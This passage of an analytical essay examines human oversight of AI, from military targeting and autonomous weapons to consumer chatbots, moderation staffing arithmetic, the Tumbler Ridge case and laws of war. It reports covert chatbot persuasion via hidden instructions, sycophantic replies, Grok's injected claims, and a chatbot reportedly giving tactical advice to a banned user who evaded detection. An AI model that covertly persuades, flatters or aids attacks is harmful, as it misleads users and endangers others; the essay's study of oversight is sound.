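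Sari disagrees about the timing. If the duty concerns a specific object, and nobody knows which object until the drone finds it, the commander can't finish verifying it at take-off. The timing greatly affects what the commander has to do, but both sides can identify the three launchers, and an investigator could examine the wreckage of each.

### Ekelhof's objection

Merel Ekelhof, then a legal researcher at VU University Amsterdam, argued that debates about human control rely on a false picture of how attacks happen. Ekelhof's example, in the 2018 ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons*, is an F-16 pilot who sets out on a cloudy night, in heavy rain, to bomb a military compound. Staff at headquarters have already identified the compound, taken legal advice and estimated the damage to civilians. The pilot flies to where the GPS-guided bomb can reach the target, the aircraft's computer suggests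 when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot will probably never see the compound and does no legal analysis during the flight.

It is debatable whether pressing that switch counts as meaningful human control. If it does not, a routine mission by a crewed aircraft fails the standard campaigners want to set for autonomous weapons. Ekelhof thinks it is more useful to ask how the military organisation as a whole controls its targeting decisions.

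*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) follows those decisions through NATO's targeting process, drawing on conversations with more than 50 military practitioners. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences, before the process starts. The commander then turns political aims into military objectives, after which staff develop and check individual targets. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 percent of this work. Software that determines which images an analyst sees may therefore influence who dies as much as software in the weapon does. The outdated database entry for the school in Minab and the chatbot's error about the Chinese ship fit this argument well.

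In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, Lena Trabucco goes back further, to the people who design the weapon. Developers set limits on what the system can do, and planners decide whether to use it in a city or over open sea. The designers of the operator's screen also have some influence, because an operator may respond differently to a 95 percent chance that the target is an enemy than to a one-in-twenty chance that it isn't, although the two are equivalent.

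If so many people share control, each may assume that someone else has checked. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the campaign group Article 36 wanted the law to require control over individual attacks. Elsewhere, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise a Dutch proposal, under which commanders would exercise meaningful control at the planning stage, as overly permissive. The criticism makes sense because a commander who approved a target in the morning can't see the bus that pulls up outside it in the afternoon. However, Ekelhof does not say that planning is enough, and explicitly denies that the pilot's role is negligible.

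Ekelhof's objection shows that no one person at the end of the process makes the whole decision, but a single attack still differs substantially from everyday AI use. In Ekelhof's account, the commander still approves, rejects or suspends each target that staff propose for the final list. Sari also describes target selection as a long chain of choices, but holds that the duty to verify applies to a particular person or object. Many people make decisions about the same compound, and their decisions lead to one explosion. An investigator can then work back from the damage through the pilot, the target list, the legal advice and the intelligence.

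### Five months with a chatbot

Suppose a woman runs a bakery with a friend. In January she asks a consumer chatbot to help her write a tactful email to him about unpaid invoices. The answer is useful, and she starts using the chatbot most evenings. She describes his lateness, then his spending, then things he said years ago. Its replies are sympathetic and accurately summarize what she tells it. In June, after 600 messages, she ends the partnership and the bakery closes.

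It is hard to find a decision in this story that anyone could have reviewed. None of the chatbot's hundreds of replies told her to close the bakery. She herself decided to end the partnership, and the chatbot took no action. The provider's staff made relevant decisions too, such as how sympathetic the model should sound, but they made them for millions of users before she had typed anything. As in Ekelhof's account of targeting, many people contributed, but here their contributions never came together in a file on the bakery.

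She was also the only person supervising the conversation. The provider may have had software scanning for forbidden content, but the conversation contained none. Her business partner might have objected to much of what she wrote, but he didn't know about the conversation.

It is unclear whether the conversation harmed anyone. She and her business partner both lost their income. But if he had been taking money from the till, ending the partnership may have been wise, and the chatbot may have helped her see that. A reviewer with all 600 messages couldn't tell, because the transcript contains only her side. An intelligence analyst who doubts a target can at least ask for another satellite image.

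There is also no obvious point at which somebody should have stepped in. The law requires soldiers to suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, but no single message here revealed a problem. Each reply was about as reasonable as the one before. Intervening over an email in January would have been absurd, and by June it was too late. Intervention would also have had a downside, since she is an adult entitled to make decisions about her business, and few people want a stranger reading their messages to protect them from their own choices.

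Slow, ordinary chatbot conversations provide no clear occasion for review, but others contain something close to an attack in the legal sense. A user may ask for instructions for making a nerve agent, or write that they intend to kill themselves tonight. A single reply can then matter a great deal and the harm may be permanent, so the provider can prepare a rule for that moment and perhaps bring in a person. Agents that work for an organisation also take separate actions, such as payments, which their deployer can count.

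### When the user is the overseer

Part of the difficulty is that the woman had several roles at once. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a way to separate them, based on what a person's involvement causes. A person "in the loop" is constitutive, like a gate, because the process needs their contribution. A person "on the loop" is corrective, like a switch, because they can only step in.

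On this classification the F-16 pilot is a gate, because the bomb stays on the aircraft until the pilot releases it. That does not make the pilot an effective overseer. Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for a corrective role in which the overseer is systematically prepared to monitor the system and is in a position to intervene in a way that substantially reduces risk, so somebody who clicks "approve" on everything isn't overseeing the process, even though they are a necessary part of it.

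Overseers can correct a system at different times. Some watch it live and can stop an output before it takes effect. Others read the logs every week and change how the system will behave. Others set limits in advance and revise them as they learn how the system behaves. Baum and Laux think limits set in advance may still work for AI agents that act too fast, and in too many places, for anyone to follow.

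The woman is a switch for the chatbot's replies, because they appear without her approval and she can only challenge or ignore them afterwards. She is also a gate, because nothing happens to the bakery unless she acts. Baum and Laux accept that one person can have both roles, but they warn that somebody who takes part in a process may lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. She is also one of the people affected, which their causal classification is not designed to capture. Although she is in a position to correct the chatbot, nobody has prepared her to do it.

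Her judgment may also have changed over the five months. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form their views separately from a system and people who think through it. Their test is whether the person could have reached the same judgment by independent means. They give the example of a doctor who supervises an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. After long use, the doctor's idea of what a dangerous case looks like comes partly from the system's predictions, so even when overriding the system, the doctor is checking it with a judgment it helped to form.

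The woman may be in a similar position. By May, she might see her partner's lateness as part of a pattern of disrespect because the chatbot once summed it up that way. When the chatbot then suggests setting firmer boundaries, the advice seems sound because it agrees with what she now believes.

Baum and Laux argue that this could happen, but they don't measure how often it does. They cite evidence that algorithmic risk scores can change people's decisions and sometimes make them worse, but reading a risk score is quite different from five months of conversation. An analyst who uses Maven every day could also come to see the battlefield as the software presents it, so the problem isn't limited to chatbots. But the army can give the same images to a second analyst who hasn't seen the software's suggestions.

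Baum and Laux recommend something similar when one person has to be both participant and overseer. Someone independent should review the overall pattern of decisions, and the system should show the participant any disagreements with outside benchmarks. A consumer chatbot could do a little of this by asking the woman how her partner would describe the same events. But the chatbot would still rely on her account, so a friend who knows them both would probably be a better check.

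### Does influence build up unseen?

The bakery story is invented, and it would be easy to invent one in which the chatbot saves the business. Still, the bakery story illustrates a common fear that individually harmless replies add up to something nobody notices. An experiment published in November 2026 tested one version of this fear.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each participant's existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject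 could come up naturally. The other two groups used a chatbot without the instruction, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert version would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open version by 21. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although the 0.05-point shift on the five-point scale was just statistically significant.

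The covert arguments were rare. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. This low exposure explains only part of the weak result. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people the arguments had not reached, the effect roughly doubled to 0.068, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The arguments were also brief. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open version.

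There was little sign that influence accumulated. Surveys during the eight weeks found no detectable effect in any week and no clear upward trend. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the subject later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but they were no more persuaded. Influence may even have faded. The effect was about 0.1 among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, but only about 0.06 among those who had one in the week before it. The researchers warn against reading this comparison as causal, because the participants' own behaviour determined who was in each group.

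The persuasion did not go entirely unnoticed. People who had the covert version were slightly more inclined to think the chatbot was biased and was trying to persuade them, by a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages.

All this is good evidence against the idea that a company can easily change its users' politics with a hidden instruction. The researchers had chosen a subject on which opinions should be easy to move, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. But they told the chatbot to be restrained and did not train it specifically to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study. A determined company might do better, though it would run a greater risk of being caught.

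The experiment is much weaker evidence about the bakery. The covert arguments had little effect partly because people rarely discussed anything related to basic income, whereas the woman brought up her business partner almost every evening. A smaller test in the same study is closer to her situation. During the four weeks of preparation, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was told either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slant that users don't know about can therefore have a lasting effect when they are already discussing the subject.

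Flattery also differs from the persuasion in this experiment, where a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against what people believed. A flattering chatbot agrees with them, so they have less reason to suspect bias. To find out whether flattery does lasting damage, researchers could randomly assign people to use a flattering or a candid version of the same model for several months, then compare their decisions and friendships. A short laboratory experiment can show that flattery changes a judgment that day, but not whether the effect grows. Surveys are even less informative about dependence, because if heavy users are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to it because they already were.

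Even a long randomised trial could miss rare and serious harm. If a chatbot drove one user in 10,000 into a crisis, a trial with 3,160 participants would probably include no cases. Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. Providers have data on far more users, so it would be useful for them to publish the share of users who show signs of crisis.

But such a figure can be well above the true rate. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a provider's 100 million weekly users, or 100,000 people, is in crisis. The provider's software detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It will flag 90,000 people correctly and almost 100,000 wrongly, so the published rate will be nearly twice the true one. Even an accurate rate would not show that the chatbot had caused the crises, because people already in distress may seek out a chatbot to talk to. The provider could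 still use the rate to estimate how much help to have ready. If the provider randomly assigned users to two versions of a model and the rate was higher with one of them, that would be evidence of a causal effect.

### What to oversee instead

If no single reply is worth reviewing, people could instead oversee a product feature, a model version or a pattern of use. Velez and colleagues unintentionally showed why features matter. After five weeks, only a third of the group with the hidden instruction had encountered basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and, a week later, put suggestions for conversations about money and the economy on its home page. In the remaining three weeks, the share rose to 60%. The researchers calculated that this would have taken 11 more weeks at the earlier pace.

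Someone reading individual conversations would have had trouble noticing what the two features did. But each feature had a launch date and a team that decided to launch it, and the team could have tested it on some users first or withdrawn it later. In these respects, a feature launch is more like an attack than a chatbot's reply is. Prior approval is also more reasonable for launches than for replies, because launches are far less frequent and each one can affect every user. A company could, for example, require a named person to approve the change before a chatbot starts remembering past conversations or messaging users first.

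The same applies to a new version of a model or a change in the provider's standing instructions. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. No user could have known from one odd answer how widespread the problem was, but a tester who asked the chatbot the same set of questions every day would soon have noticed. Velez and colleagues recommend such independent audits because covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's output. An audit of single questions would still miss a fault that develops over 600 messages, so testers would also need to run long simulated conversations.

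Approving a model version is similar to what the ICRC asks of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon, because one person has to judge in advance everything the system might do. The ICRC considers this feasible only with tight limits on the targets, the area and the time. A general-purpose model is released to the public with hardly any such limits. Testing before release can find faults that affect many users, but nobody can foresee every situation in which the model will be used.

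The remaining option is for a provider to look for patterns of use, such as a user returning to the same quarrel on 80 evenings out of 100. This would be the delayed kind of correction that Baum and Laux describe, in which people review what has already happened and change what happens next. It suits slow harm better than the other options, but the patterns are ambiguous. Someone who writes to a chatbot every night may be isolated or may be learning a language. Monitoring individuals also means keeping and analysing very private conversations.

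A less intrusive version would show the pattern to the user. The woman could have received a note in March saying that she had discussed her partner on 50 evenings and had not yet mentioned raising any of this with him. Software could produce the note without any employee reading her messages, and she could ignore it. Such notes might not work, but the provider could test them by sending them to a random half of the users who fit the pattern.

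The options are more limited for open-weight models. The provider can test a version before publishing it, but other people build the features around it. When someone runs the model privately at home, only that person can notice a pattern of use.

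## How many decisions people can review

Some chatbot messages, such as a threat to kill somebody, do deserve individual attention from a reviewer. Whether they can get it depends on the number of reviewers, which a short formula gives:

N = f × q × t ÷ h

N is the number of reviewers on duty each day, q is the number of decisions a day, f is the share of those decisions they review, t is the number of seconds each review takes, and h is the number of seconds a reviewer works in a day. The examples below set h to 28,800, the number of seconds in an eight-hour day, which generously assumes that nobody takes a break.

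### From 1,000 targets to billions of messages

If a military reviewer spent 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, about as many as US and Israeli forces struck on the first day of the Iran war, the work would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour working days. So 63 people could finish it in a day, or 13 people in a week. They would have to be trained analysts with recent satellite images, but a large armed force could provide that many, or twice as many if it wanted an independent second check on every target. When officers rush through a list of planned targets, it is because their commanders have chosen to work that way.

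However, the formula leaves out deadlines. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to assess a single radar track, and more reviewers would not have given them more time.

An agent working inside an organisation can make roughly as many decisions as a military system. If an agent pays 200 invoices a day and an employee needs three minutes to check each one, the checks take ten hours, which two employees can cover. At 20,000 payments a day, the company would need 125 employees working eight-hour days, and the agent might not be worth buying.

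Consumer chatbots operate on a much larger scale. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. One Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. At that rate, reviewing every ChatGPT message would take about 1.7 million people working eight hours a day, more than the roughly 1.3 million on active duty in the US military. Reviewers would need more than 20 seconds to follow a complicated conversation.

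The number of messages a day is probably much higher than 2.5 billion by now. That figure is still the latest that OpenAI has officially disclosed, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, but it dates from when ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion, an OpenAI executive said in an interview reported in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If the average user still writes as often as in 2025, that makes about 4.3 billion messages a day, which would require 3 million reviewers. Even this may be too low, since OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The calculations below use the published 2.5 billion.

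### Adding an automatic filter

A provider can save labour by reviewing fewer messages, which means lowering f. Reading a random 1% of messages would take about 17,400 reviewers, who would find only about 1% of the harmful ones. Random sampling therefore helps estimate how common a problem is but does almost nothing to stop it.

Instead, a filter selects the messages for review. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is harmful, and that the filter catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These rates are illustrative. If users send 2.5 billion messages a day, 2.5 million are harmful. The filter catches 2.25 million of those and misses 250,000. It also flags almost 25 million harmless messages. Reviewers then receive about 27 million messages a day, about 8% of them harmful, and the provider needs about 19,000 reviewers.

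The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Messages flagged a day | Share of flags that are correct | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 million | 8% | 18,900 |
| Harm is ten times rarer (0.01%) | 25.2 million | 0.9% | 17,500 |
| Filter catches 99% of harm | 27.5 million | 9% | 19,100 |
| Filter wrongly flags 0.1%, not 1% | 4.7 million | 47% | 3,300 |
| Each review takes five minutes | 27.2 million | 8% | 283,600 |

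The filter's false-alarm rate affects staffing far more than its other properties do. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by about 1,000 to one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces most of the reviewers' work. If harmful messages became much rarer, a provider would still need almost as many reviewers, because they spend nearly all their time on false alarms. The time per review affects staffing just as strongly, but shortening reviews makes them worse. Reducing false alarms instead lets the provider spend more time on each remaining case.

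A second filter can reduce the number of messages people have to review. If a slower, more capable model rechecks the 27 million flagged messages, discards 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the harmful messages, about 3.4 million remain, most of them harmful. The provider then needs about 2,400 reviewers. This works only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. The second filter also raises the number of harmful messages that nobody reviews from 250,000 to about 360,000.

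Providers can also look at accounts instead of single messages. Someone planning an attack may write about it many times, and the filter needs to catch only one of those messages. A cautious filter that catches half of harmful messages would catch at least one out of five about 97% of the time, if its chance of catching each message didn't depend on whether it caught the others. That assumption is too optimistic for a user who has found a way of writing that the filter doesn't recognise.

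### How providers and platforms review at this scale

OpenAI's real system has the same basic structure, as described in its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated tools scan what users write and do, including classifiers, which sort content into categories, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context and look at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a longer investigation, which only a few cases receive. If the investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company tells the police. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also describes combining automatic detection with user reports and action against accounts.

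In 2025 OpenAI wrote that "a small team" reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others. The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how many cases such a team could review. With 200 members (an invented number) spending ten minutes on each case, it could review 9,600 cases a day, or one for every 260,000 messages. The filter would have to flag no more than that. A provider's staffing therefore helps determine which conversations count as suspicious enough to read.

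Some kinds of harm are much easier to filter than others. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. A file either matches a known illegal image or it doesn't, but a message about shooting people could be a threat, part of a thriller or a question about history.

Social media companies have reviewed content at this scale for longer. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to submit a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a user's content. The European Commission's public database contains 3.8 billion such statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Software made 43% of the decisions with no human involvement.

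The total is a poor guide to how platforms handle speech, because a few marketplaces dominate it. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*. A person may not have looked closely at every decision in the other 57%, because some were partly automated.

According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies, which have reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

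People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and many who have one never appeal, so these percentages are not error rates for moderation as a whole. Still, 50 million reversals mean that the first decision-maker, whether a person or a program, made a lot of mistakes. Because the user knows about the decision and has a reason to complain, the platform can find these mistakes without checking every decision again.

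Appeals would do less for chatbots than for social media. Users banned by OpenAI can appeal to the company, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* page. But nobody appeals when the company wrongly decides to do nothing, because the person in danger hasn't seen the conversation. On social media, other people can see a threatening post and report it. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, accepts disputes about harmful content that a platform has left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, but no chatbots.

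### Douek's case for supervising the system

In the 2022 *Harvard Law Review* article *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued that regulators wrongly pictured moderation as something like a court, in which a moderator applies a rule to one post and an appeal corrects any mistake. Platforms make far too many decisions for this to work, and the choices that matter most come earlier, when somebody decides how sensitive a filter should be, which languages get human moderators and which kind of error is worse. A successful appeal restores one post but doesn't change the setting that caused the mistake.

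Douek therefore wanted regulators to supervise the system. Platforms would have to explain in advance how they planned to enforce their rules, then report how well the plan had worked. They would also have to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying, so that commercial or political interests could not easily affect enforcement.

The arithmetic supports this argument more strongly for chatbots than for social media. In the example above, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% means reviewers have over 22 million fewer messages to check each day, a reduction that more careful review of individual cases could not achieve. A regulator could also inspect the false-alarm rate without reading everyone's messages.

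A system can still do serious injustice to particular people when its average results look good. If a filter works well overall but regularly mistakes one dialect for aggression, people who speak that dialect need a way to complain, and the regulator may learn of the problem from their complaints. System supervision also requires information that the company controls, and a company that chooses its own measurements can pick ones that make its system look good.

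The Digital Services Act gives individual users reasons for decisions and a way to appeal them. It can also impose stricter duties, including yearly risk assessments and outside audits, on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had about 159 million monthly users there by April 2026, when the Commission was still assessing whether to apply the stricter duties to it (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

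### The account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and a staff member at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, explained what happened in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

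Other accounts suggest that the staff disagreed. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged company leaders to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Standard. The leaders decided against it. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that people who had been at the school filed 30 complaints in September. They allege that the safety team had found a credible threat to real people, and that executives responsible for public relations overrode its recommendation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that political or public relations factors played any part. No court has settled the matter. If the allegation is true, it is a clear example of what Douek's separation of staff is meant to prevent.

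Whichever version is right, a shortage of reviewers was not the problem. The filter picked this account out of hundreds of millions, and people read what the user had written and had enough time to discuss it. The referral decision depended on a threshold the company had set in advance and on who had the authority to apply it.

The second failure was in detecting the account that the attacker opened after the ban. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but the company found this account only after the police had released her name. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarised a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT had given her tactical advice through the second account. The magazine did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. If the report is correct, the filter recognised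 neither the user nor the content of her messages. Banning someone also achieves little if they can open a new account, and it may leave the company knowing less about them.

OpenAI changed its rules both before and after the attack. According to O'Leary, it had made its criteria more flexible, so that staff could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on the thresholds in its automated systems. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the original account to the police if the company discovered it today.

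That is easy to say once everyone knows the outcome. A fair test of the new criteria would also count the other accounts that the company would report to the police under them. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 1,200 people, is planning a serious attack, and that the company identifies 90% of them. Suppose also that its filter and reviewers together wrongly flag only one in 100,000 of the other users. Police around the world would receive about 1,080 correct reports and 12,000 mistaken ones.

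Whether that would be acceptable is partly a moral question. Many police forces would welcome a tip with a one-in-twelve chance of preventing a mass killing. But the 12,000 would include novelists, teenagers making bad jokes and people in distress, and a visit from armed officers can go badly wrong. OpenAI has similarly said that it limits its reports because broader alerts could cause unintended harm. The company could make this trade-off much easier to judge by publishing how many accounts its staff review for violence, how many they refer and what the police later find.

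David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, thinks companies should not make the trade-off themselves. He called for a national minimum threshold that would apply to all of them, CP24 (2026) reported. Such a rule would publicly set how much risk justifies a report, but a regulator would still have to test whether each company's filter found the right accounts.

### The privacy cost of review

Human review on this scale means that strangers read private conversations. Al-Sibai wrote in the online magazine Futurism that many people were angry when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned chats and might report some users to the police. Their objection applies most strongly to false alarms. With the illustrative filter above, reviewers read 11 harmless messages for every harmful one. If the filter's mistakes were independent, a person who sent 100 harmless messages would have a 63% chance of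 having at least one read by a reviewer. In mid-2025, the average ChatGPT user sent 100 messages in about four weeks.

OpenAI's filter must flag a much smaller share of messages if a small team can handle the work. But each case may expose more than one message, because reviewers also need to look at the surrounding conversation and earlier behaviour to tell a threat from a short story. Careful reviewers of military targets also look at more evidence than hasty ones, but studying a satellite image of a warehouse more closely doesn't usually reveal details of anyone's private life.

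The loss of privacy could also make people less safe. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot if doing so could lead to a police report, and then the chatbot can't suggest a helpline or a friend to call. OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument. To respect users' privacy, it does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

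Providers can limit the intrusion on privacy without giving up human review. OpenAI says its reviewers have restricted access to user information and work within secure systems. A provider could go further by hiding names until a reviewer decides a case is serious, or by logging which conversations each reviewer opens so that an auditor can check for misuse of that access. If it also left more of the work to software, fewer people would read private messages, but more users would be banned without a person considering their case.

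Outside supervision of these choices has already proved difficult. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February 2026 for information about its policies and about ChatGPT's interactions with the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The company did not comply, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the documents. OpenAI asked a court to review the order. It may have a good legal argument, but nine months after the attack the commissioner still didn't have the documents.

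People who want to be sure that no reviewer reads their messages can run an open-weight model on their own computer. The provider then reviews none of their messages, however many reviewers it employs. This gives the same privacy to someone writing about a divorce and someone planning an attack.

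## The law an overseer applies, and who pays for mistakes

OpenAI's staff judged the Tumbler Ridge account against a threshold their own company had written. An officer who reviews a planned strike applies international humanitarian law, which neither the officer's unit nor the maker of the software can rewrite. Overseers of general-purpose AI have no comparable body of rules. But people whom AI harms in civilian life can often get the mistake corrected or receive compensation, which is seldom possible for people in a war zone.

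### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Suppose again that analysts suspect a warehouse of holding rockets. The officer reviewing the strike has to apply three rules.

Distinction means directing attacks only at military targets. Enemy fighters are lawful targets, and so are civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A warehouse is normally a civilian building, but it becomes a target if the enemy stores 40 rockets in it. If the enemy moved the rockets out last night and doesn't plan to bring more, the warehouse is a civilian building again, but an overseer relying on last week's satellite image wouldn't know that.

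The proportionality rule protects civilians who are not the target of an attack. Suppose the rockets are still there and a family of five lives next door. The commander must not attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If enemy crews are about to fire the rockets at a town, the advantage is large. If the rockets have rusted beyond use, there is almost no advantage, and five deaths would clearly be excessive. The test is what the commander could expect before the attack, so a commander who reasonably believed the house was empty has not broken this rule if somebody was at home.

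Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians, even when a strike would satisfy the other two rules. If the family leaves for the market at eight every morning and the rockets will stay until noon, the commander should wait. A smaller bomb might wreck the warehouse and leave the house standing. Attackers must also give an effective warning if circumstances permit. If a bus pulls up outside, somebody has to weigh the expected deaths again.

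More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that sets out these rules in detail. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but customary international law still binds all three. Customary law consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law obliges them to. Most governments and scholars regard the basic rules as customary law, and the United States accepts them in substance.

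The legal disagreements are about details, but some of those details determine who is killed. The United States holds that an oil refinery can be a lawful target if its revenue sustains the enemy's war effort, while many other states think the link to the fighting is too remote. The Pentagon also long denied that customary international law requires attackers to presume that a person or building is civilian when in doubt, and changed its legal manual on this point only in 2023.

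Proportionality leaves the most to judgment, because no treaty says how many deaths are excessive. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said in 2000 that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh military advantage and civilian deaths differently. Armies sometimes set their own figures. Sources in +972 Magazine's report on Lavender, which the Israeli army disputes, said officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter. Many lawyers would call that plainly unlawful, even though it exceeds no number in the treaty.

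Two honest reviewers could therefore reach different decisions about the warehouse. They would still apply the same test, and both would want to know how many rockets there were, when the enemy might fire them and who was next door. A military lawyer can learn that test in training and apply it to every target for the rest of a career.

### The freedom not to fire

None of the three rules explicitly requires a human to apply it. If a machine could apply them more accurately than soldiers do, the case for letting it do so would be strong. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that machines could do this, but still object to weapons that attack without human control.

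Their argument starts from the fact that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never oblige them to. In one of their examples, taken from his memoir of the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The soldier was a lawful target, and a machine that attacks whatever the law allows would have fired. Orwell did not, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked too much like a fellow human being.

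Other writers have based this argument on compassion. The obvious objection is that soldiers also feel anger and cruelty, and sometimes kill people whom the law protects. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this objection by basing their case on choice itself. They argue that human dignity includes the ability to refuse to do something permissible, for any reason, and that a targeted person keeps some hope as long as another person might refuse to attack.

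This argument is more convincing for infantry than for much of modern air warfare. The F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's example never saw the compound, so could not have noticed a detail like someone's trousers. People on the ground also cannot tell whether the aircraft above them has a human operator, so it is hard to see how their hope could depend on there being one.

Shany and Shereshevsky's second argument doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Armies do not normally attack every lawful target they could reach. If machines did, a war could become far more destructive even if nobody broke the law. This is a good reason to be careful with any system that makes attacks easy, although an army could also limit the number of attacks by giving its machines fewer weapons or narrower orders.

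The two scholars accept that a machine that greatly reduced suffering might be justified despite the loss of choice. They also accept that their objection would be weaker against a machine that could hold back as people do, although they see few signs that states plan to build one. They want states to make a strong case for such weapons before using them, preferably in the legal reviews that new weapons already undergo.

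They don't think the argument extends to decision-support systems. In their example, a commander's software shows a weapons cache and no civilians in a residential building. The commander may be very unlikely to question that assessment in the middle of a battle, but can still decline to attack. Evidence on how far people defer to such systems is mixed. In one experiment they cite, national security experts were less willing to start military action when the intelligence analysis came from AI rather than human analysts.

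A formal ability to refuse is a low standard, since even the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name had it. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge separate, serious concerns about how accurate such systems are and how well people can check them, so no one should take their argument as reassurance about a hurried approval.

Civilian rules also leave room for leniency. A contract may allow a company to charge a late fee, but an employee might waive it for a customer whose husband has just died. An agent told to collect every fee would charge her. The company can prevent or correct this more easily than an army can, by telling the agent to refer bereaved customers to a person, or by refunding the fee when she complains.

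### What states agreed in Geneva

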